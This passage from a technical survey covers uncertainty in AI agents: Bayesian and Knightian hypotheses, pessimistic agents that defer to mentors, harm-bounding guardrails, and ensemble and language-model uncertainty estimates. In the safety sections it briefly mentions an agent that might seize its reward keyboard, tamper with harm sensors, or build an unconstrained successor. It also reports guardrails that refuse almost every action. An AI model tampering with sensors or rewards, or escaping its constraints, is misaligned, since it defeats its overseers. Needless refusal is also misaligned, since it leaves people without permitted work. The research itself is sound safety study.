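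Suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.9 to the hypothesis that lever A gives a reward with probability 0.5 and lever B with probability at least 0.6. It gives the remaining 0.1 to the hypothesis that anything may happen, under which both levers have a worst-case value of 0. Lever A is worth 0.45 and lever B 0.54, so the agent pulls B, as it would without the second hypothesis. A disaster that the agent cannot influence lowers the value of every action by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the choice.

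The agent can also learn that the world is better than its most cautious hypothesis guarantees. If the odd-numbered bits in the earlier sequence are usually 1, one hypothesis can include this pattern while another leaves those bits unspecified. The agent can bet on the pattern occasionally and stop if it keeps losing. It can likewise learn a lever's bias if that bias is fixed. It has to keep assuming the worst only if an adversary may choose a new bias before each pull, because it then can't learn anything useful from past payments.

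This is a good reply for an agent that mixes its hypotheses with weights. With a union, both levers in the example would be worth 0, and the agent would be indifferent between them. The agent in the trap experiment did badly in safe worlds because its designers had combined the safe and risky hypotheses in a union. Weights avoid this, but the designer then has to choose exact numbers again, which Knightian uncertainty was supposed to make unnecessary. Appel and Kosoy's bounds reduce the problem because they hold whichever model in the class is true, whatever weight the agent would have given it. However, they limit the total loss over many rounds and don't make the agent's first actions sensible.

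### How much detail a useful hypothesis needs

It is easier to find a partial hypothesis that is true than one that also helps an agent choose its actions. Suppose a chess program's only hypothesis is that every position will be legal. This is true, but it allows positions in which the program is checkmated, so it gives the program no reason to prefer one move over another. To guarantee the program a better result, the hypothesis has to restrict what the opponent will do.

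In Appel and Kosoy's example of a household robot, fixed probabilities describe the robot's movements and the objects it handles fairly well, while sets of distributions describe the people around it. A critic can object that if the people may do anything, they may block the robot all day, so the hypothesis guarantees almost nothing. Ruling this out requires describing what people won't do in each situation. That description might need too much detail for any agent to use, which was the original objection to ordinary hypotheses.

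Defenders can answer that a limit on behaviour is much easier to state than a full account of it. A robot could learn that people rarely stand in a doorway for more than a minute, without modelling why they stand there, and that might be enough to finish its work. The approach depends on real environments having enough simple regularities like this to guarantee a useful amount of reward. The 2026 experiments don't test whether they do, because Aryal and colleagues gave the agents suitable hypotheses for each problem.

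## Turning uncertainty about the environment into caution

Nobody can list every bad outcome in a complex environment, so a designer can't program an agent to avoid each one. Some researchers have instead looked for agents that avoid whatever they don't understand. An agent can do this by using its distribution over environments to evaluate unfamiliar actions. If an action ends badly under some plausible hypothesis, the agent can avoid it or let someone else decide.

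### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that selects hypotheses in descending order of posterior weight until their total weight exceeds a threshold β, such as 0.95. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value over these hypotheses. This is the worst-case rule for credal sets, applied to a set that comes from the agent's posterior and can shrink as the agent learns.

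Such an agent rarely tries anything new, so a mentor does the exploring. The mentor may be a person or a program that the designer trusts. At each step, the agent draws one environment and one model of the mentor from its posteriors and calculates the value the mentor would achieve if both were correct. If that value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses whenever the agent's worst-case value is zero.

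In the box with the possible trap, the two settings of lever B have a weight of 0.35 each and the trap has 0.3. With β = 0.95, the agent keeps all three hypotheses. Pulling B is worth 0 in the worst case, so the agent pulls A, which is worth 0.5. Suppose it thinks the mentor either always pulls A or always pulls B, with equal probability, and draws its margin uniformly from 0 to 2. It asks the mentor only if it draws the 0.9 setting, the mentor who pulls B, and a margin below 0.4, which has a probability of 0.35 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 3.5% per step.

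If the mentor then pulls B and wins, the win rules out the trap hypothesis. After a second win, the 0.9 setting has a weight of 0.988, which is more than β, so the agent considers only that hypothesis and starts pulling B itself. If the mentor had pulled A instead, the agent would have stopped asking and stayed with A.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's own policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking tends to zero. They assume that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's real policy, and that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum. The proof gives no rate of convergence. The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives a reward of 1/2, and the mentor chooses between them at random with equal probability. In the long run, the agent chooses heads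 more than half the time.

Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. For an event E, imagine a copy of the true environment that pays nothing forever once E occurs. Leike and Hutter used a similar hell to show how a bad prior can freeze an agent, and here it serves as a safeguard. Until E happens, the copy and the true environment make identical predictions, so the ratio c between their weights stays fixed. If β is close enough to 1, the copy stays among the hypotheses the agent keeps, and causing E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or asks the mentor. The probability that it never causes E before the mentor does is at least

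1 − (1 − β) / (c · w(μ))

where w(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment. If c is 0.01 and w(μ) is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, which can raise the weight of the true environment before the agent takes over.

### The Golden Handcuffs agent

Ebtekar and Cohen get a similar effect from an agent that maximizes ordinary expected value. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is large. The agent learns from experience to expect good rewards in familiar situations. In a new situation it can't rule out −L, and it has little to gain by finding out.

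Suppose L is 99 and the agent is sure of 0.9 if it carries on as before. A novel plan promises 1 but has a probability p of leading to −99 forever. The plan is worth

(1 − p) · 1 + p · (−99) = 1 − 100p

so the agent accepts it only if p is below 0.1%. If the worst possible reward were 0, it would accept any p below 10%.

The agent follows these rules at each step t:

1. If a mentor is in the middle of a period of exploration, the mentor continues.
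2. Otherwise, with probability t^(−1/3), a randomly chosen mentor takes over for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor.
3. If no such period starts and the best available policy has a value of −1 or less, a mentor chooses this one action.
4. In all other cases, the agent takes the action with the highest expected value.

When L is 99 and the only possible outcomes are 1 forever and −99 forever, a value of −1 corresponds to a 2% chance of disaster. The agent rejects the novel plan at a much lower risk than that, but it calls a mentor for safety only when even its best plan is that dangerous.

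Exploration becomes rarer over time, but each period lasts longer. The table gives approximate figures for γ = 0.9.

| Step | Chance of starting to explore | Length of the period | Share of steps under exploring mentors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 12 steps | 56% |
| 1 million | 1% | 23 steps | 19% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 35 steps | 3% |

Ebtekar and Cohen count the steps, out of the first T, on which the agent's value falls short of the best mentor's by at least ε. They prove that this count grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε) for any ε above zero. The comparison leaves out mentors that the agent almost never selects. The 2020 agent has only one mentor and no proven rate of this kind.

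The bound on the total squared shortfall has large constants. One of its terms is 6(L + 1)² · T^(2/3), which is 60,000 · T^(2/3) when L is 99. No shortfall can exceed 1, so the total can't exceed T anyway, and with L at 99 the bound is uninformative for the first 200 trillion steps.

The expected number of steps on which the agent's value falls to −1 or less is at most L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w(μ)), however long the agent runs. If the true environment μ has a weight w(μ) of 2^(−1,000), L is 99 and γ is 0.9, this bound is about 686,000 steps.

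### Stopping complexity

The safety theorem needs a definition of novelty, because in a general environment no two complete histories are the same. Ebtekar and Cohen use stopping complexity, which Vladimir Vovk and Dusko Pavlovic introduced in 2017. The stopping complexity of a moment is the length of the shortest program that reads the agent's history from the beginning and halts exactly at that moment.

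A moment has low stopping complexity, and counts as novel, if a short program can pick it out. "Stop the first time the robot opens the red door" can be a short program, while picking out the robot's 4,817th trip down the same corridor takes a longer one. Stopping complexity doesn't measure importance, so a round-numbered step can count as novel even when nothing has changed, because "Stop at step 1,000,000" is also a short program.

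For every program that halts at the present moment, the universal prior contains environments that behave normally until then and give a reward of −L forever afterwards. The shorter the program, the more weight these environments have. If their combined posterior weight is q, the agent's value is at most 1 − (L + 1)q. When a short enough program halts at the present moment, the value therefore falls to −1 and a mentor takes over. The same calculation applies to the moment just after an action, so the agent also avoids actions that would lead to such a moment.

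For an event E that a program can recognize from the history, let K(E) be the length of the shortest program that does so. If

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on E, the agent's own policy never takes an action that brings about E until a mentor has done so. The designer doesn't have to know what E is. Unlike the 2020 theorem, this one holds with certainty and doesn't depend on how complex the environment is.

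Each additional bit in the description of E doubles the required L. An event that takes 100 bits to describe needs an L of more than 10³⁰, before counting the constant. Since the bound on the agent's shortfall grows with the square of L, protecting against moderately complex events makes the performance guarantee almost useless at any realistic time.

The results also assume that the true environment is in the agent's class and never gives a negative reward. The mentors must be safe even in situations that the agent or another mentor created. They need to know a safe action, but they don't have to recognize every dangerous one. The ideal agent is incomputable. Cohen and Hutter's version can restrict its hypotheses to those that run within a time limit, but this protects only against events that a program can recognize quickly. Ebtekar and Cohen say the resulting algorithm is still very slow.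 They also warn that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

### Bounding the probability of harm

In the talk *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, Yoshua Bengio describes a robot in front of two doors, with two equally likely theories that fit everything it has seen. Under one theory, going left kills people and going right gets cake. Under the other, going left gets cake and going right does nothing. A robot that picks one theory at random and acts on it has a 25% chance of killing someone. A robot that considers both theories can tell that going right is safe under either.

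The simplest guardrail blocks an action if its average probability of harm over the posterior exceeds a threshold. But this average can be low even if the true theory predicts harm, because the theories that predict harm may be in the minority. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) therefore look for an upper bound on the probability of harm under the true theory in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* If all theories were equally plausible, the highest harm estimate would be such a bound. When they aren't, one has to decide which theories are plausible enough to include in that maximum.

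Suppose four theories have posterior weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02, and assign an action harm probabilities of 0.001, 0.02, 0.5 and 0.9. The posterior average is about 0.065. For observations drawn independently from a fixed distribution, Bengio and colleagues instead use the estimate from the theory with the highest product of weight and harm probability. Here that is the third theory, so the estimate is 0.5. They prove that after some finite amount of data, this estimate is never below the true probability, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data that takes.

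An agent's observations usually depend on its earlier actions, so a second method does not assume independence. It goes through the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the total weight of the theories considered so far, including itself. The bound is the highest harm estimate among the theories it keeps. In the example, the bound is 0.02 if α is 0.1, 0.5 if α is 0.05, and 0.9 if α is 0.01. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, the bound holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ.

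Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a bandit with ten levers that explodes if a reward is too high. Each episode lasted at most 25 steps, and the agent considered 1,024 possible reward rules equally likely. A 95% guarantee would therefore require α below 0.00005. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it usually underestimated the harm of dangerous actions, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like the simple posterior average. The guarantee is thus most reliable at values of α that make the agent too cautious to be useful, and the paper lists limiting this overcaution as an open problem.

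In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose getting the harm estimates from a predictor that is trained to approximate the posterior and never rewarded for the consequences of its predictions. The guardrail then withholds an output if its predicted log-odds of harm exceed those of abstaining by more than a threshold.

The paper's theorem gives an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that underestimates harm on many related questions. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, multiplied by the most that training can increase that share. The paper argues that both numbers are small but does not measure them for a real system. The guarantee is also relative to the posterior, which may be wrong about the world.

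### The shared argument

These proposals rely on much the same argument:

1. For every harmful action, at least one of the agent's hypotheses predicts serious harm.
2. That hypothesis has enough posterior weight when the agent has to decide.
3. The agent rejects any action for which a hypothesis with that much weight predicts serious harm.
4. Whenever the agent rejects an action, it has a safe alternative.

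If all four premises are true, the agent can avoid causing harm. The designer can make the third premise true by choosing a strict enough β, L or α. In the 2024 paper, the hypothesis that predicts harm is the true theory, whose weight is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior value. For the two agents with mentors, the hypotheses that predict harm are invented environments that turn bad after a simple, unprecedented event. The existence of a safe alternative is an assumption in every case.

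### When safety requires something new

Suppose a robot looks after a building, a fire starts, and the only way to save the people inside is to break down a door. Neither the robot nor its mentors have ever done this. With L = 99, suppose waiting is worth 0.2 and breaking down the door is worth 0.9 if nothing goes wrong. The robot breaks down the door only if it estimates the chance of disaster at less than 0.7%. At 1%, it waits. It also doesn't call a mentor for safety, because 0.2 is well above −1.

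If the fire itself is novel enough to lower the value of every option to −1, a mentor takes over, and the result depends on whether the mentor thinks of the door. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent rejects good novelty along with bad. They suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, provided someone can verify that those mentors are safe. The safety theorem would still hold if the building burned down, because it restricts what the agent's own policy does, not what happens while the agent stands by.

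In the exploding-bandit experiment, an episode ended if the guardrail rejected every action, so refusing to act was always safe. The 2026 rule is better suited to the fire because it compares acting with abstaining. If people die with probability 0.5 when the robot waits and 0.1 when it breaks the door, the rule allows the robot to break the door. But the rule would also allow an action with a 0.5 chance of killing them, since that is no worse than waiting. The robot also has to estimate the danger of an action without direct data on it.

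### When the harm looks familiar

Suppose a robot hands out the same medicine every day, and one batch has contamination that the robot can't observe. The delivery isn't novel, so no mentor takes over. If contamination is rare, the true probability of harm is low, and a bound that gives a low probability is correct even though someone gets hurt. It's fair to call this bad luck, since no agent with the same information could have known the batch was contaminated.

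That defence doesn't work if the medicine is harmful and the mentors have been handing it out without noticing the harm. Ebtekar and Cohen's theorem also covers repeated events. The agent's own policy can cause the nth occurrence of E only if n · log₂²(n + 1) exceeds L · 2^(−K(E) − C). If the right side is 50, the mentors have to cause the first six occurrences, but the agent may then repeat their mistake and cause the seventh. The theorem does give some protection against gradual harm, because "the first time a patient has received 100 doses" is a simple event even if each dose looks the same as the one before.

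Harm can also look familiar because the data about it are wrong. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory about when harm occurs with one about when the sensors report harm. They make the same predictions as long as the sensors work. If α is small enough, the guardrail keeps both theories and can block a first attempt to tamper with the sensors. But once the sensors have failed, new data favour the theory about sensor reports.

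Cohen and Hutter make a similar, informal argument about an agent whose operators type in its rewards. The agent may not know whether its reward is the number typed or the operators' satisfaction. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out, but a sufficiently pessimistic one would leave it alone, because seizing it would probably not satisfy the operators.

Bengio and colleagues leave open whether a finite dataset contains enough information for the posterior to reflect the relevant hazards. Making the agent more pessimistic doesn't solve this problem for the contaminated medicine. The hypothesis that today's delivery is fatal and the hypothesis that tomorrow's is fatal fit past data equally well, so an agent cautious enough to act on such hypotheses would never deliver any medicine.

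## Estimating uncertainty in trained agents

The proposals for cautious agents all need a list of hypotheses with a weight for each. A trained neural network has no such list, only a large set of parameters that turn an input into a prediction, none of which represents an environment. Researchers therefore have to estimate what the network could still learn from its outputs, or build the network to represent more than one hypothesis.

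### Substitutes for a posterior

The usual method is to train several networks on the same task from different random starting parameters. Each member of this ensemble counts as one hypothesis, and all have equal weight. Their average prediction replaces the mixture ξ, and their disagreement replaces the epistemic term. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares the members to doctors. The uncertainty is aleatoric if every doctor is too unsure to make a diagnosis, and epistemic if each is sure of a different diagnosis. Their average opinion may be the same in both cases.

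An epistemic neural network, a design that Ian Osband and colleagues introduced in 2021, can do this with one network. Besides its ordinary input x, it receives a random number z, called the epistemic index. With z held fixed, the network acts as a single hypothesis, and a different z gives a different hypothesis. An ensemble is the special case in which z is the number of a member. The joint prediction for two percepts uses the same z for both:

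P(y₁, y₂) = average over z of p(y₁ | x₁, z) · p(y₂ | x₂, z)

Suppose lever B's win probability is 0.9 for half the values of z and 0.1 for the other half. The network then assigns a probability of 0.41 to two wins in a row, as the mixture does. A network that doesn't use z and always outputs 0.5 assigns them 0.25.

A test on single pulls can't detect this difference, because both networks have an expected log loss of 1 bit. When two pulls of the same lever are scored together, the expected losses are 1.68 and 2 bits. With ten pulls, the losses differ by at least 4.3 bits. Joint predictions can therefore show whether a network represents that there is something left to learn, while accuracy on separate examples can't.

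### Members that agree because of their training

Disagreement among the members of an ensemble may be largely unrelated to the epistemic term. Young proves this first for networks trained on many problems drawn from a prior, each with its own hidden facts.

Suppose a network trains on thousands of boxes, each with its own setting of lever B. For each box, the network receives some payments from lever A and predicts a payment from B. Payments from A contain no information about B, so the best prediction over all the boxes is 0.5. Every network that trains for long enough converges to this prediction, whatever its starting parameters. The disagreement between networks therefore vanishes, but the epistemic term stays at 0.368 nats because nobody has pulled B.

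Young's experiment used this set-up with ensembles of eight small networks. Averaged over ten repetitions, their disagreement was 0.231 nats with a training budget of 10 and 0.00035 nats, about 660 times smaller, with a budget of 30,000. The first figure is closer to the correct value, but only because training hadn't yet removed the effect of the random starting parameters. In an ensemble sampled from the true posterior, some members would have predicted 0.9 and others 0.1.

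Calibration tests don't reveal the problem, because a prediction is calibrated if events given a probability of 0.5 happen half the time, and B pays half the time across all the boxes.

A network in this position might still represent what it could learn about B. If its training had also included boxes with payments from B, we could add an imaginary win on B to its input. A rise in its prediction from 0.5 to 0.82 would show that it treats the payments as dependent on each other. Comparing copies of the network wouldn't show this, because every copy would predict 0.5 without the imaginary win and 0.82 with it.

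### Members that disagree because of where they started

The opposite failure occurs when the data leave some parameters undetermined. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on one data point, with inputs (1, 0) and output 3. Training moves w₁ to 3 but leaves w₂ at its starting value, because changing w₂ doesn't affect the error. Each member of an ensemble of such models then predicts its own starting value of w₂ for the inputs (0, 1).

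The ensemble's predictions have the same standard deviation as the starting values, whether that is 0.1 or 10, even though the data are the same in both cases. If a reasonable prior for w₂ has a standard deviation of 1, the ensemble's variance is a hundred times too small at 0.1 and a hundred times too large at 10.

Young proves the general version for linear models with more parameters than data points. If α is the scale of the starting values and τ the scale of the prior, the ensemble's variance differs from the true posterior variance by a factor of (α/τ)². In experiments with 60 parameters, 20 data points and 256 ensemble members, the measured variance matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%. It equalled the true posterior variance only when α equalled τ.

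Ordinary ensembles lie between these two extremes, and Young's proofs don't show how far off any particular ensemble is. Osband, John Aslanides and Albin Cassirer described a remedy for the second failure in 2018. They showed that ensemble members can be samples from the posterior if their starting values come from the prior and training keeps them anchored to those values. This requires choosing a prior and defending it, which most ensembles were meant to avoid.

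Heiss and colleagues instead correct the ensemble after training. They list many settings that change its spread, including the learning rate, the batch size and whether each member sees all the data. Their method adjusts each member's scores (the numbers a network computes before turning them into probabilities) with two constants:

new score = [average score + c₂ · (member's score − average score)] / c₁

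The constant c₁ adjusts how confident each member is, and c₂ adjusts how much the members disagree. The method chooses the pair that gives the lowest log loss on held-out data. In the preliminary results, this lowered the log loss on text classification by up to 15% compared with other calibration methods. Five networks recalibrated this way could do better than as many as 50 networks recalibrated with the standard single constant.

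But held-out data that contain only pulls of A can't show how much the members should disagree about B. The log loss also scores one label at a time, so a good score doesn't show that the joint predictions are right.

### Uncertainty in a conversation

A deployed language model is usually a single network. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that treating it as a posterior with all its weight on one hypothesis makes the epistemic term zero. Under the formula, everything the model doesn't know then counts as noise, including facts it could look up. Researchers have tried several substitutes, such as ensembles of small add-on networks. Lin and colleagues also cite some evidence that the distinction between noise and missing knowledge exists inside the model. In that work, small classifiers used a model's internal activity to separate questions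 with no definite answer from questions that a larger model could answer.

Kirchhof and colleagues think the division itself, into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, doesn't fit agents that talk to people. One of their reasons is a 2024 comparison of many estimation methods, in which the "aleatoric" and "epistemic" estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so the two contained almost the same information.

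Their other reason is that the classification can change during a conversation. Uncertainty about the right answer is reducible while the agent can still ask the user questions, becomes irreducible once the agent stops asking, and becomes reducible again if the agent thinks of another question.

Kirchhof and colleagues propose three research topics in place of the division:

- Underspecification uncertainty arises because the user has left out information or hasn't made the task clear. In a dataset of Google queries, 56% of the test questions were ambiguous in this way.
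- Interactive learning means choosing follow-up questions that help with the current request, without asking so many that the user gives up.
- Output uncertainty concerns how the agent expresses the doubt that remains. It could describe the competing answers, explain why it can't decide and mention what would settle the matter.

They concede that the old terms remain useful when a designer is choosing training data, and that a plain number is better than an explanation when another program has to act on it. They also concede that an agent might learn to ask good questions by imitating recorded conversations, though it could then ask for something the user has already said.

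Their case is stronger against the two labels than against the formalism. They write the prediction for an underspecified request as

P(y | x) = Σ P(t | x) · P(y | t)

where t is the task the user may have in mind (they use an integral). This is a mixture, with possible tasks in place of possible environments. The user's intention can be part of the hidden state of a POMDP, and asking a question is then one of the agent's actions. The Bellman equation gives the value of asking without anyone having to decide whether the uncertainty is epistemic.

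### Three reasons for the same doubt

Lin and colleagues reviewed 120 core papers and classified them by the source of the uncertainty, the method of estimating or using it, and the stage of the agent's work. They distinguish five sources, which is more useful to an agent than distinguishing two, because each source suggests a response.

| Source | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | An instruction with several valid readings | Ask the user |
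| Epistemic | A missing or outdated fact | Look it up, or defer |
| Tool or environment | An unreliable service | Repeat the call or check elsewhere |
| Accumulated | An early mistake that affects later steps | Go back or make a new plan |
| Other agents | Agents that agree because they share an error | Weigh their claims and keep dissenting views |

Suppose an assistant has to arrange dinner at a restaurant with two branches. Consider three versions of the request:

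- **Ambiguous request:** The user has one branch in mind but didn't name it. There is an 80% chance that it is the branch near the office.
- **Missing fact:** The user wants the branch with a garden but doesn't know which one that is. The assistant is 80% sure it is the one near the office.
- **Noisy tool:** The user has named the branch and wants to know whether it has a free table. The assistant thought both answers equally likely until it called a booking tool that is right 80% of the time.

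The table gives the chance that the assistant's answer is correct after each action, assuming that the user and the restaurant's website are reliable and that the tool's errors are independent.

| Action | Ambiguous request | Missing fact | Noisy tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer now | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Ask the user | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Read the website | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Call the tool twice more | 80% | 80% | 90% |

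One more call to the tool would leave the assistant's average chance of being right at 80%. If the second report agreed with the first, the assistant would be 94% sure, but there is a 32% chance that the reports would conflict and leave it at 50%. Three reports would help because the assistant could follow the majority. If the tool returned a stored answer each time, further calls wouldn't help.

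A single confidence score is 80% in all three versions, so it can't distinguish between a missing fact, an ambiguous request and a noisy tool. Separate scores for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty would distinguish only the missing fact from the other two. Lin and colleagues class the ambiguous request as aleatoric, and they class the tool's noise the same way at the moment the agent receives the report.

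The assistant needs to estimate how much each action would help. Lin and colleagues use a measure called intervention advantage, the expected utility of intervening minus that of carrying on. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0, and interrupting the user subtracts 0.05, asking has an advantage of 0.15 for the ambiguous request and −0.05 in the other two versions. The measure also accounts for how harmful a mistake would be. A 20% risk of opening the wrong file is much less serious than a 20% risk of sending an email to the wrong person.

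### Confidence over a whole task

A long task involves many such decisions, and an agent can be calibrated at every step without being calibrated about the task as a whole. In Lin and colleagues' example, a task has two steps, and both succeed only if the same coin lands heads. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 is calibrated for each. Multiplying the two confidences gives 0.25, but the task succeeds half the time. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, both confidences are still calibrated, but the task always fails.

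Lin and colleagues looked for this dependence in real runs. In ALFWorld, a simulated household that agents explore through text, both models they tested were more likely to succeed at a step when they had succeeded at earlier ones, so multiplying the steps' success rates underestimated the agents' reliability. In chains of questions, they found the effect in only one of four conditions, and barely there. They also derived a limit on the error from multiplying, but in a typical 20-step task the limit becomes uninformative once the correlations reach about 0.13.

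In one evaluation protocol, the agent estimates the probability that the whole task will succeed at several checkpoints, rather than multiplying the probabilities of individual steps. The evaluator compares these estimates with actual success rates separately for each checkpoint, because errors at different stages can cancel. Suppose an agent always claims 70% confidence. At 900 early checkpoints, 75% of the tasks go on to succeed, and at 100 late ones, only 25% do. The pooled success rate is 70%, which matches the agent's stated confidence and hides the fact that it is badly overconfident near the end.

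Pooling did hide overconfidence at late steps in the experiments, which covered four models and tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence also did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number, a poor result for methods that simply ask an agent how sure it is. Figures for late steps are less certain than those for early steps because fewer runs last that long, and Lin and colleagues recommend reporting how many runs each figure includes.

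### Whether agents explore

Even a calibrated agent may not try to reduce its uncertainty. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) put agents in three simulated environments without a task and told them to find out as much as they could in 100 steps. Each agent's score was the share of a fixed list of places, objects and possible actions that it discovered. A second agent, always the small model Qwen3-4B, then attempted tasks using the first agent's notes.

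| Explorer | Share discovered | Change in the second agent's success, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Training Qwen3-4B to complete tasks made it explore less, and notes from weak explorers did more harm than good. But the result for Claude Opus 4.5 shows that at least one language-model agent can explore. Ye and colleagues did not test any newer models.

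They then trained Qwen3-4B with one exploration run for every five task runs, rewarding it for what it discovered. After this training, its success rate was 77.2% without a separate exploration phase and 79.5% with one. After training on tasks alone, the rates were 73.9% and 73.5%. In failed runs, exploration training reduced the rate of repeated actions from 63.4% to 24.9% and raised the rate of recovery from errors from zero to 20.1%.

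The discovery score measures coverage, whether or not the discoveries are useful, and the agent faces no penalty for the steps it takes in the exploration phase. A Bayes-optimal agent would explore only as long as it expected the information to be worth the steps. These results therefore show that some agents explore too little to do their tasks well, but they don't show how close any agent comes to the optimal amount of exploration.

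Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, introduced Task2Quiz, a method that gives an agent a set of tasks and then quizzes it about the world it worked in. They used it to build T2QBench, a benchmark with 30 text-based worlds, 224 tasks and 1,967 questions about such things as where objects are and which key fits which lock. GPT-5.1 completed 69% of the tasks and answered 50% of the questions correctly. Qwen3-32B, with its full history in context, completed 34% of the tasks but answered 59% of the questions correctly.

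The scoring may explain part of this reversal. If an agent never had the chance to observe a fact, the correct answer to a question about it is that the question can't be answered. An agent that sees little of the world can therefore score well by recognizing what it hasn't seen, which is useful but different from knowing about the world.

The scoring also weakens one of the study's conclusions. Agents did worst on questions that require active investigation, such as whether a box is locked. GPT-5.1 scored 36% on these. Liu and colleagues attribute the low scores to a lack of exploration, but they designed the scoring so that agents wouldn't lose points for facts they had no opportunity to observe. The scores may instead mean that agents forget what they found, or claim to know things they never checked.

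### Giving the agent an explicit belief

*Align While Search* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adds the missing list of hypotheses outside the language model, whose parameters never change. The agent searches a simulated home for an object. It keeps written guesses about the household, such as that mugs are usually near the sink, and a probability for each kind of place where the object might be. Before each move, the language model predicts what the agent might see in various places and how its probabilities would change. The agent then checks the place where it expects entropy to drop the most.

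An agent trained on expert searches repeated the room sequences from its training in 84.5% of its searches, although the objects were now in different places. The method addresses this failure with an explicit belief. With LLaMA-70B in ALFWorld, it succeeded 76.0% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ReAct, a standard method that alternates reasoning and action. With GPT-4, it succeeded 90.0% of the time, slightly below the 93.3% of a rival method that keeps no probabilities.

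Bae and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed.

| Version | Success | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 74.6% | 19.8 |
| Initial guesses, never updated | 82.8% | 14.5 |
| Updated beliefs, always checking the likeliest place | 82.4% | 11.7 |
| Full method | 87.4% | 13.8 |

Most of the improvement over random search came from the model's initial guesses about where people keep things. Updating the beliefs made searches shorter, but it made them more successful only when the agent also used the beliefs to seek information. In successful searches, the full method reduced the entropy of the agent's beliefs by 0.87 on average, compared with 0.39 for an agent without it.

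These beliefs are only a rough substitute for a posterior. The language model adjusts them by following prompts, and Bae and colleagues use the predicted information gain only to rank actions. With smaller models, the rankings hardly changed with what the agent saw. The method also assumes that objects do not move during the search.

Even exact information gain wouldn't always show which action is best. Suppose a mug is in the cupboard with probability 0.9 and in the sink with probability 0.1. Checking either place reveals where the mug is, so both checks have the same information gain. But the agent needs 1.1 checks on average to reach the mug if it starts with the cupboard, and 1.9 if it starts with the sink.
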